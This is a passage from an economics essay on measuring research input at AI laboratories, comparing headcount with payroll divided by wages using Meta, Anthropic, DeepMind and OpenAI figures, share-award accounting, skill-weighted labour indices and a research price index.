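The evidence doesn't settle how much each explanation contributes. Large computing budgets make the superstar explanation plausible, but the targeted poaching in China fits the other explanation better. Neither requires researchers to have become more skilled. The second offer to Deitke was double the first, and the expected pay of an ordinary Chinese researcher doubled in a year. It is hard to believe that ability rose nearly as much in either case. The supply of qualified people also responds slowly to a sudden increase in pay, as it did in American physics in the 1980s.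 One Chinese headhunter thinks only about 200 people in the country can lead a large training project.

Headcount can also mislead when companies compete for each other's researchers. An employee told 华尔街见闻 that ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires away the other. Counting both teams in full will overstate research input if they do much of the same work.

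### What company accounts show

Meta's accounts confirm that its spending grew much faster than its staff. In the second quarter of 2026, its research and development expenses were $21.7 billion, 67% more than a year earlier, while its total headcount was 1% lower. The cost of paying employees in shares rose 58%, to $7.7 billion. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that pay, excluding severance, grew because of technical staff hired over the past year, "particularly AI talent".

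The 67% covers all research and development at Meta, including work on smart glasses and virtual reality, and counts computing costs as well as pay, so it does not measure growth in spending on AI researchers. Meta also spent $1.18 billion across the company on severance in that quarter, which raised its costs without paying for any future research. Its headcount still included about 8,000 people affected by the job cuts. Without them, it would have fallen by about 11% instead of 1%.

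The famous packages can explain only part of the rise in share-based pay. Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers before it froze recruitment in its AI division in August 2025, according to CFO Dive. Even if 50 of them earned $60 million a year each, entirely in shares, they would have cost $750 million a quarter, while share-based pay rose by $2.8 billion. At least 70% of the increase must therefore have come from other employees or later recruits, unless the average package was larger than Deitke's.

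Offers that researchers refuse don't appear in the accounts, and spending estimates based on news reports should exclude them too, because they buy no research. Tulloch's reported offer averaged up to $250 million a year, so adding it to the $600 million paid to the ten recruits in the example would overstate their cost by up to 42%. A refused offer can still increase spending indirectly, because the researcher's current employer may raise their pay to match it.

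Retention pay has the same effect on a larger scale. If a laboratory gives each of 1,000 researchers a $1.5 million bonus to stay, it spends an extra $1.5 billion and has the same 1,000 researchers. The bonuses may prevent a fall in research input, but dividing the larger wage bill by a general wage would show a rise. Dividing by researchers' own pay can produce the same error if the salaries come from job advertisements, which usually don't include retention bonuses.

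Employees usually receive shares gradually over several years, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave. American companies generally record the cost over the same years, based on the shares' value when awarded. A company that gives a recruit $240 million of shares vesting evenly over four years therefore records $60 million a year. If the share price doubles, the recruit may end up with $480 million, but the recorded cost doesn't change.

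The hiring date also affects the annual cost. If that recruit joins on 1 July, the company records $30 million in the first calendar year and $60 million in the second, although the same person does the same job. This happened at Meta, which told investors that its 2026 costs would include a full year of expenses from 2025 hires. Comparing the wage bill with the average number of employees during each year, instead of the number at year-end, removes most of this error.

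Some packages may never pay out in full. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* says that most of the $200 million or more reportedly promised to Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, depended on Meta's share price and on his staying for several years. Other packages reportedly included large cash bonuses or shares that vested immediately. Dividing a package's headline figure by four can therefore overstate or understate the pay for a particular year. Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year, but could have paid $100 million in the first year.

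Companies also hire researchers through deals with their employers. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead the new laboratory. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire the founders and some researchers of the coding start-up Windsurf and to license its technology. It had made a similar $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024.

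Little of this money appears as pay. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta reported spending $15.1 billion on stakes in private companies, including Scale AI, according to VectorShift. It recorded these purchases as investments, separate from the $12.9 billion it reported for research and development that quarter. If even a tenth of the price of the Scale AI stake was for hiring Wang and the colleagues who came with him, Meta spent $1.4 billion on hiring that its wage bill doesn't include. This is more than twice the combined annual pay of the ten recruits in the example.

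Adding the full price to the wage bill would be just as misleading, because Meta also acquired a large share of a working business. To estimate what Meta paid for the people, we would have to subtract what the stake would be worth to an investor who couldn't hire Wang. That value has no market price, so any estimate of the hiring cost is partly a guess.

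## Payrolls at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to disclose its accounts when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covered the period to the end of June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, added the third quarter. The two filings give staff numbers and staff costs, so we can use actual figures to compare headcount with spending divided by wages.

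### What $107,000 a month includes

Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The monthly figure is the total divided by three months and 5,300 employees. It covers everyone at the company and measures the employer's cost rather than take-home pay. According to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, the total includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, the employer's payroll taxes and about $1.1 billion of share-based pay. Shares therefore make up nearly two thirds of the total, and everything else comes to about $40,000 per employee per month.

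The $1.7 billion personnel cost excludes a $1.96 billion non-cash charge that Anthropic recorded in the same quarter for matching employees' charitable donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) lists this charge separately.

The figure of 5,300 employees is the headcount on 30 September, the last day of the quarter. A company that is hiring quickly has fewer employees on average during a quarter than at its end, so the cost per person was higher than $107,000 a month. Using the final headcount can cause a very large error. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in less than a year, apparently 2023. Its personnel cost in 2023 was more than twice its revenue, which IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026)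 gives as $41 million. Dividing $82 million by 300 employees gives $273,000 per person for the year, while dividing it by 85 gives $965,000.

To estimate the average number of staff in 2026, we need at least one more count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and revenue per employee of $1.4 million for the twelve months to September 2025. Revenue in those months was about $2.7 billion, which implies roughly 1,900 employees. The same calculation for the twelve months to September 2026 correctly gives 5,300, so the ratio seems to use the number of staff at the end of the period. Because the $1.4 million is rounded and we have to guess revenue for the last quarter of 2024, the true number could be from 1,800 to 2,200.

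If staff grew at a steady percentage rate between September 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic had about 4,100 employees at the end of June and an average of 4,700 during the third quarter. That average implies a cost per person of about $121,000 a month, or $1.45 million a year. Dividing by 5,300 instead gives $1.28 million a year.

### 5,300 people or 57,000 effective researchers

Anthropic's staff cost $6.8 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Dividing this payroll by an illustrative graduate wage of $120,000 gives about 57,000 effective researchers, or nearly 11 for each employee.

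The result depends heavily on the wage used and on whether share-based pay is included. Dividing by a graduate wage of $100,000 gives 68,000. Keeping the wage at $120,000 but excluding share-based pay gives 21,000. The costs and wages also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's costs include benefits and the employer's payroll taxes, while surveys of graduates' income leave these out.

Taken literally, 57,000 effective researchers would mean that the average Anthropic employee, including those in sales and accounting, is worth 11 typical graduates. In the filing, the company argues that the density of talent matters more than its quantity, which offers some support for looking beyond headcount. But the company is describing itself to investors, and we can't tell from its claim whether the right multiple is 2 or 11.

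An inflated level would not distort estimates of growth if the multiple stayed constant, but at Anthropic it has changed a great deal.

### Growth over one year

Anthropic's personnel cost in the first half of 2026 was $3.152 billion, which EconoTimes reports as a 486% increase from a year earlier. This implies a cost of about $538 million in the first half of 2025. Again assuming that hiring was steady between known dates, Anthropic had an average of about 1,200 employees in the first half of 2025 and about 3,200 in the first half of 2026. The table uses an assumed 3% rise in the general graduate wage, to $120,000.

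| Measure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headcount (estimated) | 1,200 | 3,200 | 2.7 times |
| Personnel cost | $538 million | $3.15 billion | 5.9 times |
| Cost per person, annual rate | $0.9 million | $2.0 million | 2.2 times |
| Annual personnel cost ÷ graduate wage | 9,200 | 52,500 | 5.7 times |
| Annual personnel cost ÷ Anthropic's own cost per person | 1,200 | 3,200 | 2.7 times |

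Headcount rose 2.7-fold and the number of effective researchers rose 5.7-fold. The estimate of 2.7 barely changes if there were 1,800 or 2,200 employees in September 2025 instead of 1,900.

Anthropic attributes the rise in personnel cost to a larger headcount, according to EconoTimes, but headcount can explain only part of it. If the cost per person had stayed at its 2025 level, total personnel cost would have risen to about $1.4 billion instead of $3.15 billion. Even on the most extreme reading of the staff numbers, with 940 people throughout the first half of 2025 and 5,300 throughout the first half of 2026, headcount would have grown 5.6-fold, which is still less than the growth in cost.

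The two measures lead to quite different conclusions about research productivity. Suppose we apply Cunningham and colleagues' formula for the return to research to Anthropic, assuming that efficiency triples each year and that staff are the only research input. The return is then 1.1 using headcount and 0.6 using spending divided by the graduate wage. This is only an illustration, since the tripling describes the field and not one company, but the gap is larger than any plausible error in the headcount could explain.

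Epoch AI's GATE model assumes a wage effect under which a 5.7-fold increase in spending relative to general wages would have produced only 1.8 times as much research labour. Anthropic's headcount grew considerably more. The assumption could still hold, because it is about the whole economy, whereas a single company can hire from its rivals.

Over a longer period, the gap between growth in personnel spending and growth in headcount is wider. Anthropic's personnel cost for the first nine months of 2026 was $4.8 billion, or $6.4 billion at an annual rate, up to 78 times its 2023 cost. Even if the 2023 cost was as high as three times revenue, spending grew 52-fold. Average headcount rose about 19-fold, from roughly 190 to 3,700.

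Headcount can also grow faster than spending. Between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, Anthropic's estimated average headcount rose by 46%, while its personnel cost per quarter rose by only 8%. The recorded cost per person fell from about $2.0 million a year to $1.45 million. A study comparing these two periods would therefore find much less growth in research input if it used spending rather than headcount.

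Anthropic probably didn't cut its employees' pay by a quarter in the middle of a bidding war. The assumption of steady hiring could explain part of the apparent fall, because average headcount in the first half was higher than 3,200 if the company did most of its hiring early in the year. But that average would have to be within 8% of the third quarter's to explain the whole fall. More likely, the accounts recorded unusually large share-based costs in the first half. Share-based pay was at least $1.9 billion in those six months, or $1.2 million per person at an annual rate, compared with $0.9 million in the third quarter.

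### How share awards become research spending

Anthropic's personnel cost rose by $2.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Share-based pay made up $1.9 billion of that increase and cash pay $510 million. Any measure that starts from Anthropic's spending therefore depends heavily on the accounting rules for shares.

The recorded cost of a share award depends on the shares' value on the day the company grants it. A listed company uses the market price, but a company whose shares don't trade has to estimate the price, usually with an outside appraiser who looks at recent sales of shares to investors.

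A rise in the share price can increase the recorded cost of every new award, though not of old ones. Imagine a laboratory that gives each researcher 4,000 shares a year, with each award vesting evenly over four years. In any year, a researcher earns 1,000 shares from each of the last four awards. If the price has always been $100, the annual cost is $400,000. Now the price jumps to $300 and stays there:

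| Year after the jump | Recorded share cost per researcher | Share cost ÷ $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $400,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 | $600,000 | 5.0 |
| 2 | $800,000 | 6.7 |
| 3 | $1,000,000 | 8.3 |
| 4 | $1,200,000 | 10.0 |

Wage-deflated spending on share awards to the laboratory's researchers triples, even though they are the same people doing the same work. It keeps rising for three years after the share price stops rising, because the recorded cost is in effect an average of the share prices at the time of the last four awards. A study that compared this spending with the laboratory's technical progress would find that research productivity fell in years when nothing at the laboratory had changed.

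The size of this effect depends on how a company sets its awards. If the laboratory promises each researcher $400,000 of shares a year instead of a fixed number of shares, the award shrinks to 1,333 shares when the price reaches $300, and the recorded cost stays at $400,000. A company may also do something in between, such as fixing awards in dollars but raising them when rivals' offers go up. Payroll tax adds a smaller effect, because an American employer pays 1.45% Medicare tax on the value of shares when the employee receives them, including shares from old awards.

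Private companies also often make stock awards depend on both continued employment and a stock market listing. Under American accounting rules, they can't record any cost for such an award until the listing happens. They then record the cost of all the work already done towards it at once. As a measure of research input, such a company's recorded payroll is therefore too low for years and then far too high in the quarter of the listing.

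Anthropic may see a jump of this kind. According to EconoTimes, it had $32.3 billion in unrecorded share-award costs at the end of September, or about $6.1 million per employee. Part of this is for future work, and an unknown part may depend on the listing. If Anthropic recorded all of it evenly over four years and made no further awards, its share-based cost would be $8.1 billion a year, almost twice the current rate. With no new employees, its personnel cost would rise from $6.8 billion to $10.6 billion a year, and the number of effective researchers from 57,000 to 88,000.

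Using only cash pay and benefits would avoid these problems, but it would leave out most of what attracts people to the company. It would also understate growth at any company that shifts pay from cash to shares. A better approach is to track the price of hiring by dividing the value of each year's awards by the number of years they take to vest. That requires knowing the terms of the awards, which a single line for share-based cost doesn't provide.

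A rise in the value of a company's shares can increase its reported loss without increasing its spending. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, most of it from an accounting charge that Anthropic recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. Estimating the company's spending by adding this loss to its $17 billion of revenue would give $40 billion, more than double its actual operating expenses of $17.5 billion.

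Those operating expenses are not a good measure of research spending either. They rose by 65% in three months, from $10.6 billion. Part of the increase was the charge for donations, and part was computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that such computing costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Spending on computing, like spending on staff, can therefore rise because of higher prices.

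### Who the staff are

Anthropic's figures for headcount and personnel cost include the whole company. Its commercial business has grown even faster than its staff. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Rijo. Many of the new employees probably sell to these customers, support them or keep the service running.

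As a hypothetical example, if researchers made up 60% of Anthropic's staff in the first half of 2025 and 40% a year later, their number grew 1.8-fold, from 720 to 1,280, while total staff grew 2.7-fold. Researchers' actual share likely fell too, so total headcount probably overstates the growth of research staff.

The effect on spending is harder to predict because researchers usually earn more than other employees. If 2,000 of the 5,300 employees in September were researchers who cost $2 million a year each, the other 3,300 cost about $850,000 each. Researchers would then make up 38% of the staff but 59% of the payroll, and the company-wide average of $1.28 million would describe neither group. The average is also a poor guide to packages worth tens of millions a year, such as those Meta offered in 2025. Fifty people at $60 million each would take up 44% of Anthropic's annual payroll, so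 either it has few such employees or everyone else costs much less than the average.

Neither measure counts work done by AI. *KI vor Menschen?* (2026), a German news report, relays Anthropic's statement that it now spends more on its internal use of AI than on its employees, but attributes the result to a calculating trick. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 2.8 times its personnel cost, but that total also includes computing for customers. Adding research computing to payroll would require a separate price for each.

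### DeepMind's British accounts

DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, is a British company and has to publish accounts every year. Whitfill and Wu used these accounts to calculate its average pay from 2014 to 2023, a much longer period than Anthropic's filings cover. British law requires large companies to report their average number of employees over the year, divided into categories of work, along with wages, social security and pension costs. We had to estimate Anthropic's staff numbers between two dates, but an annual average makes that unnecessary for DeepMind. The categories can also help separate technical staff from the rest, depending on how the directors define them.

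Whitfill and Wu's pay figures can't be used to deflate DeepMind's staff costs, because the division would only return its headcount. The wage has to come from an outside source, and the choice of country matters. If graduates earn the equivalent of £90,000 in America and £45,000 in Britain, a payroll of £900 million equals 10,000 effective researchers at the American wage and 20,000 at the British one. The choice doesn't affect the growth rate of DeepMind's effective researchers as long as the two wages rise at the same rate, but it makes comparing their number with Anthropic's almost meaningless.

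Exchange rates can also affect growth. DeepMind reports in pounds, but shares in its parent company, Alphabet, are priced in dollars. If the pound falls by 10% against the dollar, a new $300,000 share award costs 11% more in pounds. Dividing by a British wage would count this increase as additional research, although the researcher receives the same award.

The accounts also cover a legal company, which doesn't always match a research group. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, many of whose researchers worked for Google in the United States. The British company's payroll doesn't necessarily include them. If Google moved 200 people from American contracts to British ones, the British company's headcount and staff costs would both rise, even though Google would be doing no more research. The British accounts alone are therefore too narrow for a study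 of progress at Google DeepMind since the merger.

### OpenAI's total costs

A company's total costs can be a misleading measure of its research input, as OpenAI's 2025 financial statement shows. The journalist Ed Zitron published the audited statement, and the Financial Times verified it. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the statement shows costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Dividing those costs by a graduate wage of $120,000 would give 283,000 effective researchers. But close to half of the money went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, and some of that computing served customers instead of research. Unlike Anthropic's personnel cost, the $34 billion can't be compared with a headcount without first separating out payroll.

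## Weighting researchers by seniority and skill

Even a payroll that covers only researchers mixes people of very different ability. Headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a research team, while wage-deflated spending counts it as extra research whenever researchers' pay rises faster than the wage used as the deflator. Government statisticians estimate quality-adjusted labour with a method between the two. They sort workers into groups, measure how fast each group grows, and give more weight to the groups that earn more.

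### How statistical agencies do it

The US government's reason for weighting, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental Labor Composition for Detailed Industries* (2023), is that an hour worked by a new employee probably produces less than an hour worked by a very experienced one. A page of its methods handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, explains the calculation. The agency divides the workers in each industry into 192 groups, using eight ranges of age, six levels of education, sex, and whether people work for themselves. It then calculates:

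change in log L = Σ (s_i × change in log H_i)

L is labour input, H_i is the hours worked by group i, and s_i is that group's share of all pay, averaged over the two years. Σ adds up the results for all groups. If a group receives 30% of all pay and its hours rise by 10%, labour input rises by about 3%.

Britain's Office for National Statistics uses the same approach and justifies it by assuming competitive markets. In such a market, an employer keeps hiring from each group until one more hour of work adds only as much value as it costs. A group's share of pay then equals its share of what labour contributes to production.

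The change in labour composition is the growth of labour input minus the growth of total hours. It is zero if every group's hours grow at the same rate, so weighting matters only when the mix of workers changes. In American semiconductor manufacturing, for example, total hours fell by 1.4% in 2021, but skilled and experienced people worked a larger share of them. This raised labour composition by 2.4%, so labour input rose by 0.9%. Over the longer period from 2005 to 2021, the adjustment lowered the industry's annual productivity growth only from 2.0% to 1.9%.

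The Office for National Statistics used to call its measure quality-adjusted labour input and now calls it compositionally adjusted labour input. The new name is more accurate because the calculation reflects only movement between groups. If the average 30-year-old with a doctorate becomes less able, measured labour input stays the same.

### A laboratory with three grades

An AI laboratory could use grades instead of age and education. Suppose it doubles its junior researchers, hires some more in the middle grade, and keeps the same ten seniors. Pay rises in every grade, but most of all at the top:

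| Grade | Researchers, year 1 | Researchers, year 2 | Pay each, year 1 | Pay each, year 2 | Share of pay, year 1 | Share of pay, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60 | 120 | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | 35% | 33% |
| Middle | 30 | 50 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | 35% | 33% |
| Senior | 10 | 10 | $1.5 million | $6 million | 29% | 33% |

Headcount rises from 100 to 180, or 1.80 times. The wage bill rises from $51 million to $180 million, or 3.53 times.

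To remove the effect of higher pay, we can value both years' staff at the same salaries. At the first year's salaries, the second year's staff would have cost $81 million, which is 1.59 times the first year's actual cost of $51 million. At the second year's salaries, the first year's staff would have cost $126 million, and the second year's actual cost of $180 million is 1.43 times that. The geometric mean of 1.59 and 1.43 is 1.51.

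The agencies' formula gives almost the same answer. The average pay shares are 0.343 for juniors, 0.343 for the middle grade and 0.314 for seniors, so the change in log L is:

0.343 × log(120/60) + 0.343 × log(50/30) + 0.314 × log(10/10) = 0.413

This is a 1.51-fold increase. Labour input grows more slowly than headcount because most of the new people are juniors, so labour composition falls by 16%.

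If the laboratory's technology also improves 1.51 times as fast as before, research productivity hasn't changed. But it would appear to fall by 16% if input were measured by headcount, and by 57% if input were measured by the wage bill divided by an unchanged graduate wage.

The calculation also shows that a fixed mix of staff now costs 2.3 times as much (3.53 divided by 1.51), while average pay only doubled, from $510,000 to $1 million. Average pay understates the rise because the laboratory now employs a larger share of juniors.

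### When top pay rises

Pay rises can affect the result even when the staff stays the same, because they change the weights. A senior earned as much as five juniors in the first year and as much as twelve in the second, but nothing in the example suggests that the same ten seniors became more than twice as good relative to juniors.

If senior pay had risen to $3 million instead of $6 million, measured labour input would have grown by a factor of 1.57 rather than 1.51. If it had risen to $30 million, the factor would have been 1.35. Higher senior pay lowers measured growth here because it gives more weight to the one grade that isn't growing.

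A bidding war for senior researchers can inflate the measured growth of labour input when a laboratory later hires more of them, even if pay has stopped rising. Suppose a bidding war raises seniors' salaries in the second year, and the laboratory adds ten seniors in the third year with no other changes. Labour input rises by about a third if researchers are weighted by their second-year salaries, but by only 19% if they are weighted by their first-year salaries.

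These errors are limited, unlike errors in wage-deflated spending. Growth in labour input is an average of the groups' growth rates, so it must lie between the slowest and the fastest. In the original example, junior staff doubled and senior staff didn't grow, so no set of salaries could have produced a growth factor below 1 or above 2. Spending rose 3.53-fold and would have risen further if the seniors had earned more.

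Using each group's median pay can reduce the remaining error. In another of its descriptions of the American method, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the weights from median hourly wages. Suppose eight of the ten seniors earn $3 million and the other two earn $18 million. Their average is $6 million but their median is $3 million, so using medians gives a 1.57-fold increase. The two exceptional pay packages no longer raise the weight of all ten seniors, but any extra ability they reflect is no longer counted either.

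A study of AI could instead use the pay ratios from before 2025 for all later years. Those ratios also included some rent, but they probably reflect relative ability better than the ratios from the recent bidding war. I would report results with both sets of weights, since the gap between the results would show how much they depend on top pay.

### Estimating skill from published papers

Weights can also be based on measures other than pay. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated the human capital (skills and knowledge) of machine learning researchers from their publication records. They trained a neural network on 49,251 papers, using information such as the authors' earlier publications and citations, and the funding and ranking of their institutions. For each paper, the network compressed this information into a single number, then used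 that number and the publication date to predict the paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it.

Besiroglu and colleagues treat this number as the research team's human capital. On papers held out of the training data, it predicted more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures such as earlier citations. It also worked for researchers with two or fewer earlier publications, for whom most other measures had little or no predictive power.

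They then compared the scores with progress in 136 computer vision experiments. A team with a 1% higher score made about 0.3% more progress, after accounting for the computing power it used. This is evidence that skill matters separately from computing power, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because, as they acknowledge, human capital has no natural unit.

The scores have an arbitrary zero as well as an arbitrary unit. The network's last step is a linear regression, so adding 10 to every team's score would leave its predictions unchanged once the regression's constant adjusted. Two teams with scores of 1 and 2 could equally well have scores of 11 and 12, in which case the second team would have 9% more human capital than the first instead of twice as much. We can therefore use the scores to rank teams, but not to calculate how many ordinary researchers would replace an exceptional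 one.

Citations and journal rankings are also imperfect measures of scientific merit. Because the network uses information about institutions, a researcher who moves to a more prestigious university might receive a higher score without becoming more skilled. If a group has useful trade secrets, the method may attribute the benefits of those secrets to the group's human capital. This would be a larger problem at AI companies that keep their best methods private.

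### Whether ability falls as research expands

Grades and education levels can miss changes in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In their model, people choose whether to go to college, and then whether to do research or other graduate work. If the ablest people are already researchers, hiring more brings in less able ones.

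Ekerdt and Wu compared people who changed careers between surveys in 2010, 2013 and 2015 with those who didn't. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed. If the people who leave are those who nearly chose another career, this suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average ones.

The size of the estimated decline depends mainly on the spread of earnings, which widened among both researchers and other graduates. Ekerdt and Wu attribute all of this widening to the arrival of weaker graduates. That is a strong assumption, because new technology or changes in how pay is set could also have widened the spread. In its favour, their model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been 32% higher if their ability hadn't fallen since 1960, which is close to an earlier estimate of 30%.

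In their 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu put the decline at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. I calculate from their tests of how sensitive this figure is to the earnings data that the decline would be about 47% if a tenth of the widening had other causes.

 Such a correction would leave most of the decline in place.

Ekerdt and Wu also present evidence that doesn't rely on pay. Scientists and engineers in a younger generation had lower and more widely spread scores on a US military aptitude test than those in an older one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They acknowledge that the patent results could partly reflect differences in experience, especially if newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute.

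Allowing for a fall in researchers' ability lowers the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If American technology improves by 1.5% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply that β, the rate at which progress gets harder, is 1.72 if all researchers are equally able and 0.93 after adjusting for the decline. Nearly half of the apparent increase in difficulty therefore came from counting weaker researchers as equal to stronger ones. Ekerdt and Wu expect this effect to fade once researchers stop growing as a share of the workforce, whereas a true decline in the supply of easy ideas would continue.

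Applying the 49% to AI would be a mistake, because most of the decline comes from the expansion of college education, while AI companies mainly recruit people who are already highly educated. Ekerdt and Wu find that the choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised researchers' average ability, because research took a shrinking share of graduates. AI research is taking a growing share, so this choice should lower average ability there. The effect could also be larger than in research as a whole if few people have the skills AI research needs.

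Their method would be hard to apply to AI pay since 2025. Meta's offers widened the spread of earnings by raising pay at the top. In a model where all widening comes from weaker recruits, those offers would count as evidence that the average AI researcher had become less able.

### How much better the best researchers are

Ekerdt and Wu's data allow a rough estimate of the spread of ability among American researchers. The variance of the logarithm of researchers' earnings rose from 0.204 in 1960 to 0.416 in 2017. If pay is proportional to ability and the logarithm of pay is normally distributed, a researcher at the 99th percentile was 2.9 times as productive as the median researcher in 1960 and 4.5 times as productive in 2017. The true spread of pay was probably wider, because the surveys cap the highest incomes and include too few of the highest earners.

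On the same assumptions, someone 60 times as productive as the median would be about one in nine billion. In the earlier example based on Meta's offers, the ten expensive recruits were paid 60 times as much as their colleagues. AI research may have more extreme differences in ability than other research, and a bell curve may understate the number of exceptional people. But the gap is too large for ordinary differences in researchers' pay to support counting each recruit as 60 people. Counting each as 4.5 would raise the laboratory's research labour from 1,000 to 1,045, compared with 1,010 by headcount and 1,600 by spending divided by median pay.

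Differences in researchers' output can exaggerate differences in their ability, since some people have a lucky year. In a study of 320,000 scientists by Marek Kwiek and Lukasz Szymula, productive researchers tended to remain productive, according to a 2026 news item from the Center for Public Policy Studies. This suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. The study covers only scientists who reached the later part of their careers, so it may overstate how persistent productivity is among researchers in general.

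Models of AI progress often leave these differences out. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, treat research labour as a single quantity and don't list the spread of ability among their three biggest unknowns. This simplification doesn't distort estimates of growth if the mix of researchers stays constant, but it would for a company that had recently hired mostly juniors or mostly stars.

### Whether grades mean the same thing

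Weighting by grade works only if senior researchers are comparable across years and companies. Suppose the three-grade laboratory retitles 20 of its 30 middle-grade researchers as senior in the first year, without changing their work or their pay of $600,000 each. It now has 30 seniors, who earn an average of $900,000. The formula shows labour input rising by 21%, although the laboratory has the same people and wage bill.

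If a laboratory gives all its researchers the same title, they form a single group, so the weighted measure is identical to headcount and doesn't capture any change in skill.

Age and education are harder for a company to relabel, which makes them safer for national statistics, but they suit AI less well. For example, including Meta's pay package for 24-year-old Matt Deitke in the average would raise the weight of every young employee with the same level of education.

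Experience is an uncertain sign of skill. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because more able scientists keep publishing for longer, so young researchers are less able on average. Senior researchers may therefore be better than juniors mainly because weaker colleagues have left. In a young field that promotes people quickly, fewer weaker researchers have had time to leave, so a senior title is a less reliable sign of ability.

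Relative ability can also change within a grade. If the laboratory's 60 new juniors are 20% less able than the original 60, its junior labour grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of doubling, and its total labour input grows by a factor of 1.46 rather than 1.51. To detect this, the laboratory would need to measure both groups' skill in the same way, such as with a standard test or an assessment of their work that didn't depend on their pay.

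### Whether pay reflects productivity

The weights also assume that a group earning twice as much as another is twice as productive. The American agency puts men and women in separate categories to allow for differences in their occupations and in how their pay rises with experience. But if an employer pays women less than equally productive men, hiring women in place of men will lower its measured labour input.

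Ekerdt and Wu tested an extreme version of the assumption by attributing differences in pay and careers between immigrants and US-born people entirely to ability. This implied that immigrants had 85% more research ability on average in 2021, which would put the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of the US-born. They rejected this as extremely implausible, so such differences between groups must partly have other causes.

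In AI, competition between employers can raise top pay above a researcher's contribution, as Meta's offers showed. This affects a weighted count less than it affects spending divided by wages, because a pay rise changes the weights only if it changes relative pay. If every grade's salary triples, the pay shares stay the same and measured labour input doesn't change.

### Whether researchers can be added up

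Ekerdt and Wu calculate total research labour by adding up researchers' abilities, so one person with an ability of 2 counts as much as two people with an ability of 1. Research teams may not work this way, for instance if only a senior researcher can tell which experiments are worth running.

Suppose every project in the three-grade laboratory needs one senior. The laboratory can then run only ten projects in each year. If those projects already had enough staff, the 80 new people add nothing, but the weighted measure of research input still rises by 51%.

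Working together can also make people more productive. Suppose advice from a senior makes each junior 5% more productive. With six juniors per senior, as in the first year, the advice adds as much output as 0.3 of a junior. With twelve, as in the second, it adds as much as 0.6 of a junior, if the senior has time to advise them all. The senior has become more valuable without becoming more skilled, which could explain part of the rise in senior pay. Keeping the old pay ratios would then give seniors too little weight.

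## A price index for AI research: wages, compute and AI labour

Spending shares can serve as weights for computers as well as for grades of staff. Cunningham and colleagues use them to combine three inputs to AI research: human researchers, experimental compute, and inference compute (the computing power that runs finished AI models). They count inference only when it is used for research, not when it is used to answer customers' questions.

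Cunningham and colleagues combine the three inputs into a single quantity, research effort. In doing so, they assume that human and AI researchers benefit equally from past discoveries and find it equally hard to improve on them. This assumption lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers might achieve.

### Deriving the index

Let L be the number of researchers, E experimental compute, K inference compute used for research, and R research effort. Growth rates (g) are natural logarithms here, so an input that triples in a year grows by log 3, or about 1.10. The growth of research effort is then:

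g_R = ε_L × g_L + ε_E × g_E + ε_K × g_K

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which R rises when its input alone rises by 1%. Nobody can observe them directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer them from how companies spend their money.

Suppose a company wants to achieve a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible. If its last dollar of compute adds more than its last dollar of pay, it should move money from staff to compute. It has minimised its costs only when the last dollar adds the same amount everywhere, which means that each input's price is proportional to what one more unit of it adds:

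price of input = μ × (extra R from one more unit)

The constant μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by the quantity of the input turns the left side into spending on that input, and the right side into μ × R × ε. Spending on each input is therefore proportional to its elasticity. If doubling every input doubles R, the elasticities add up to one, so each equals that input's cost share, S:

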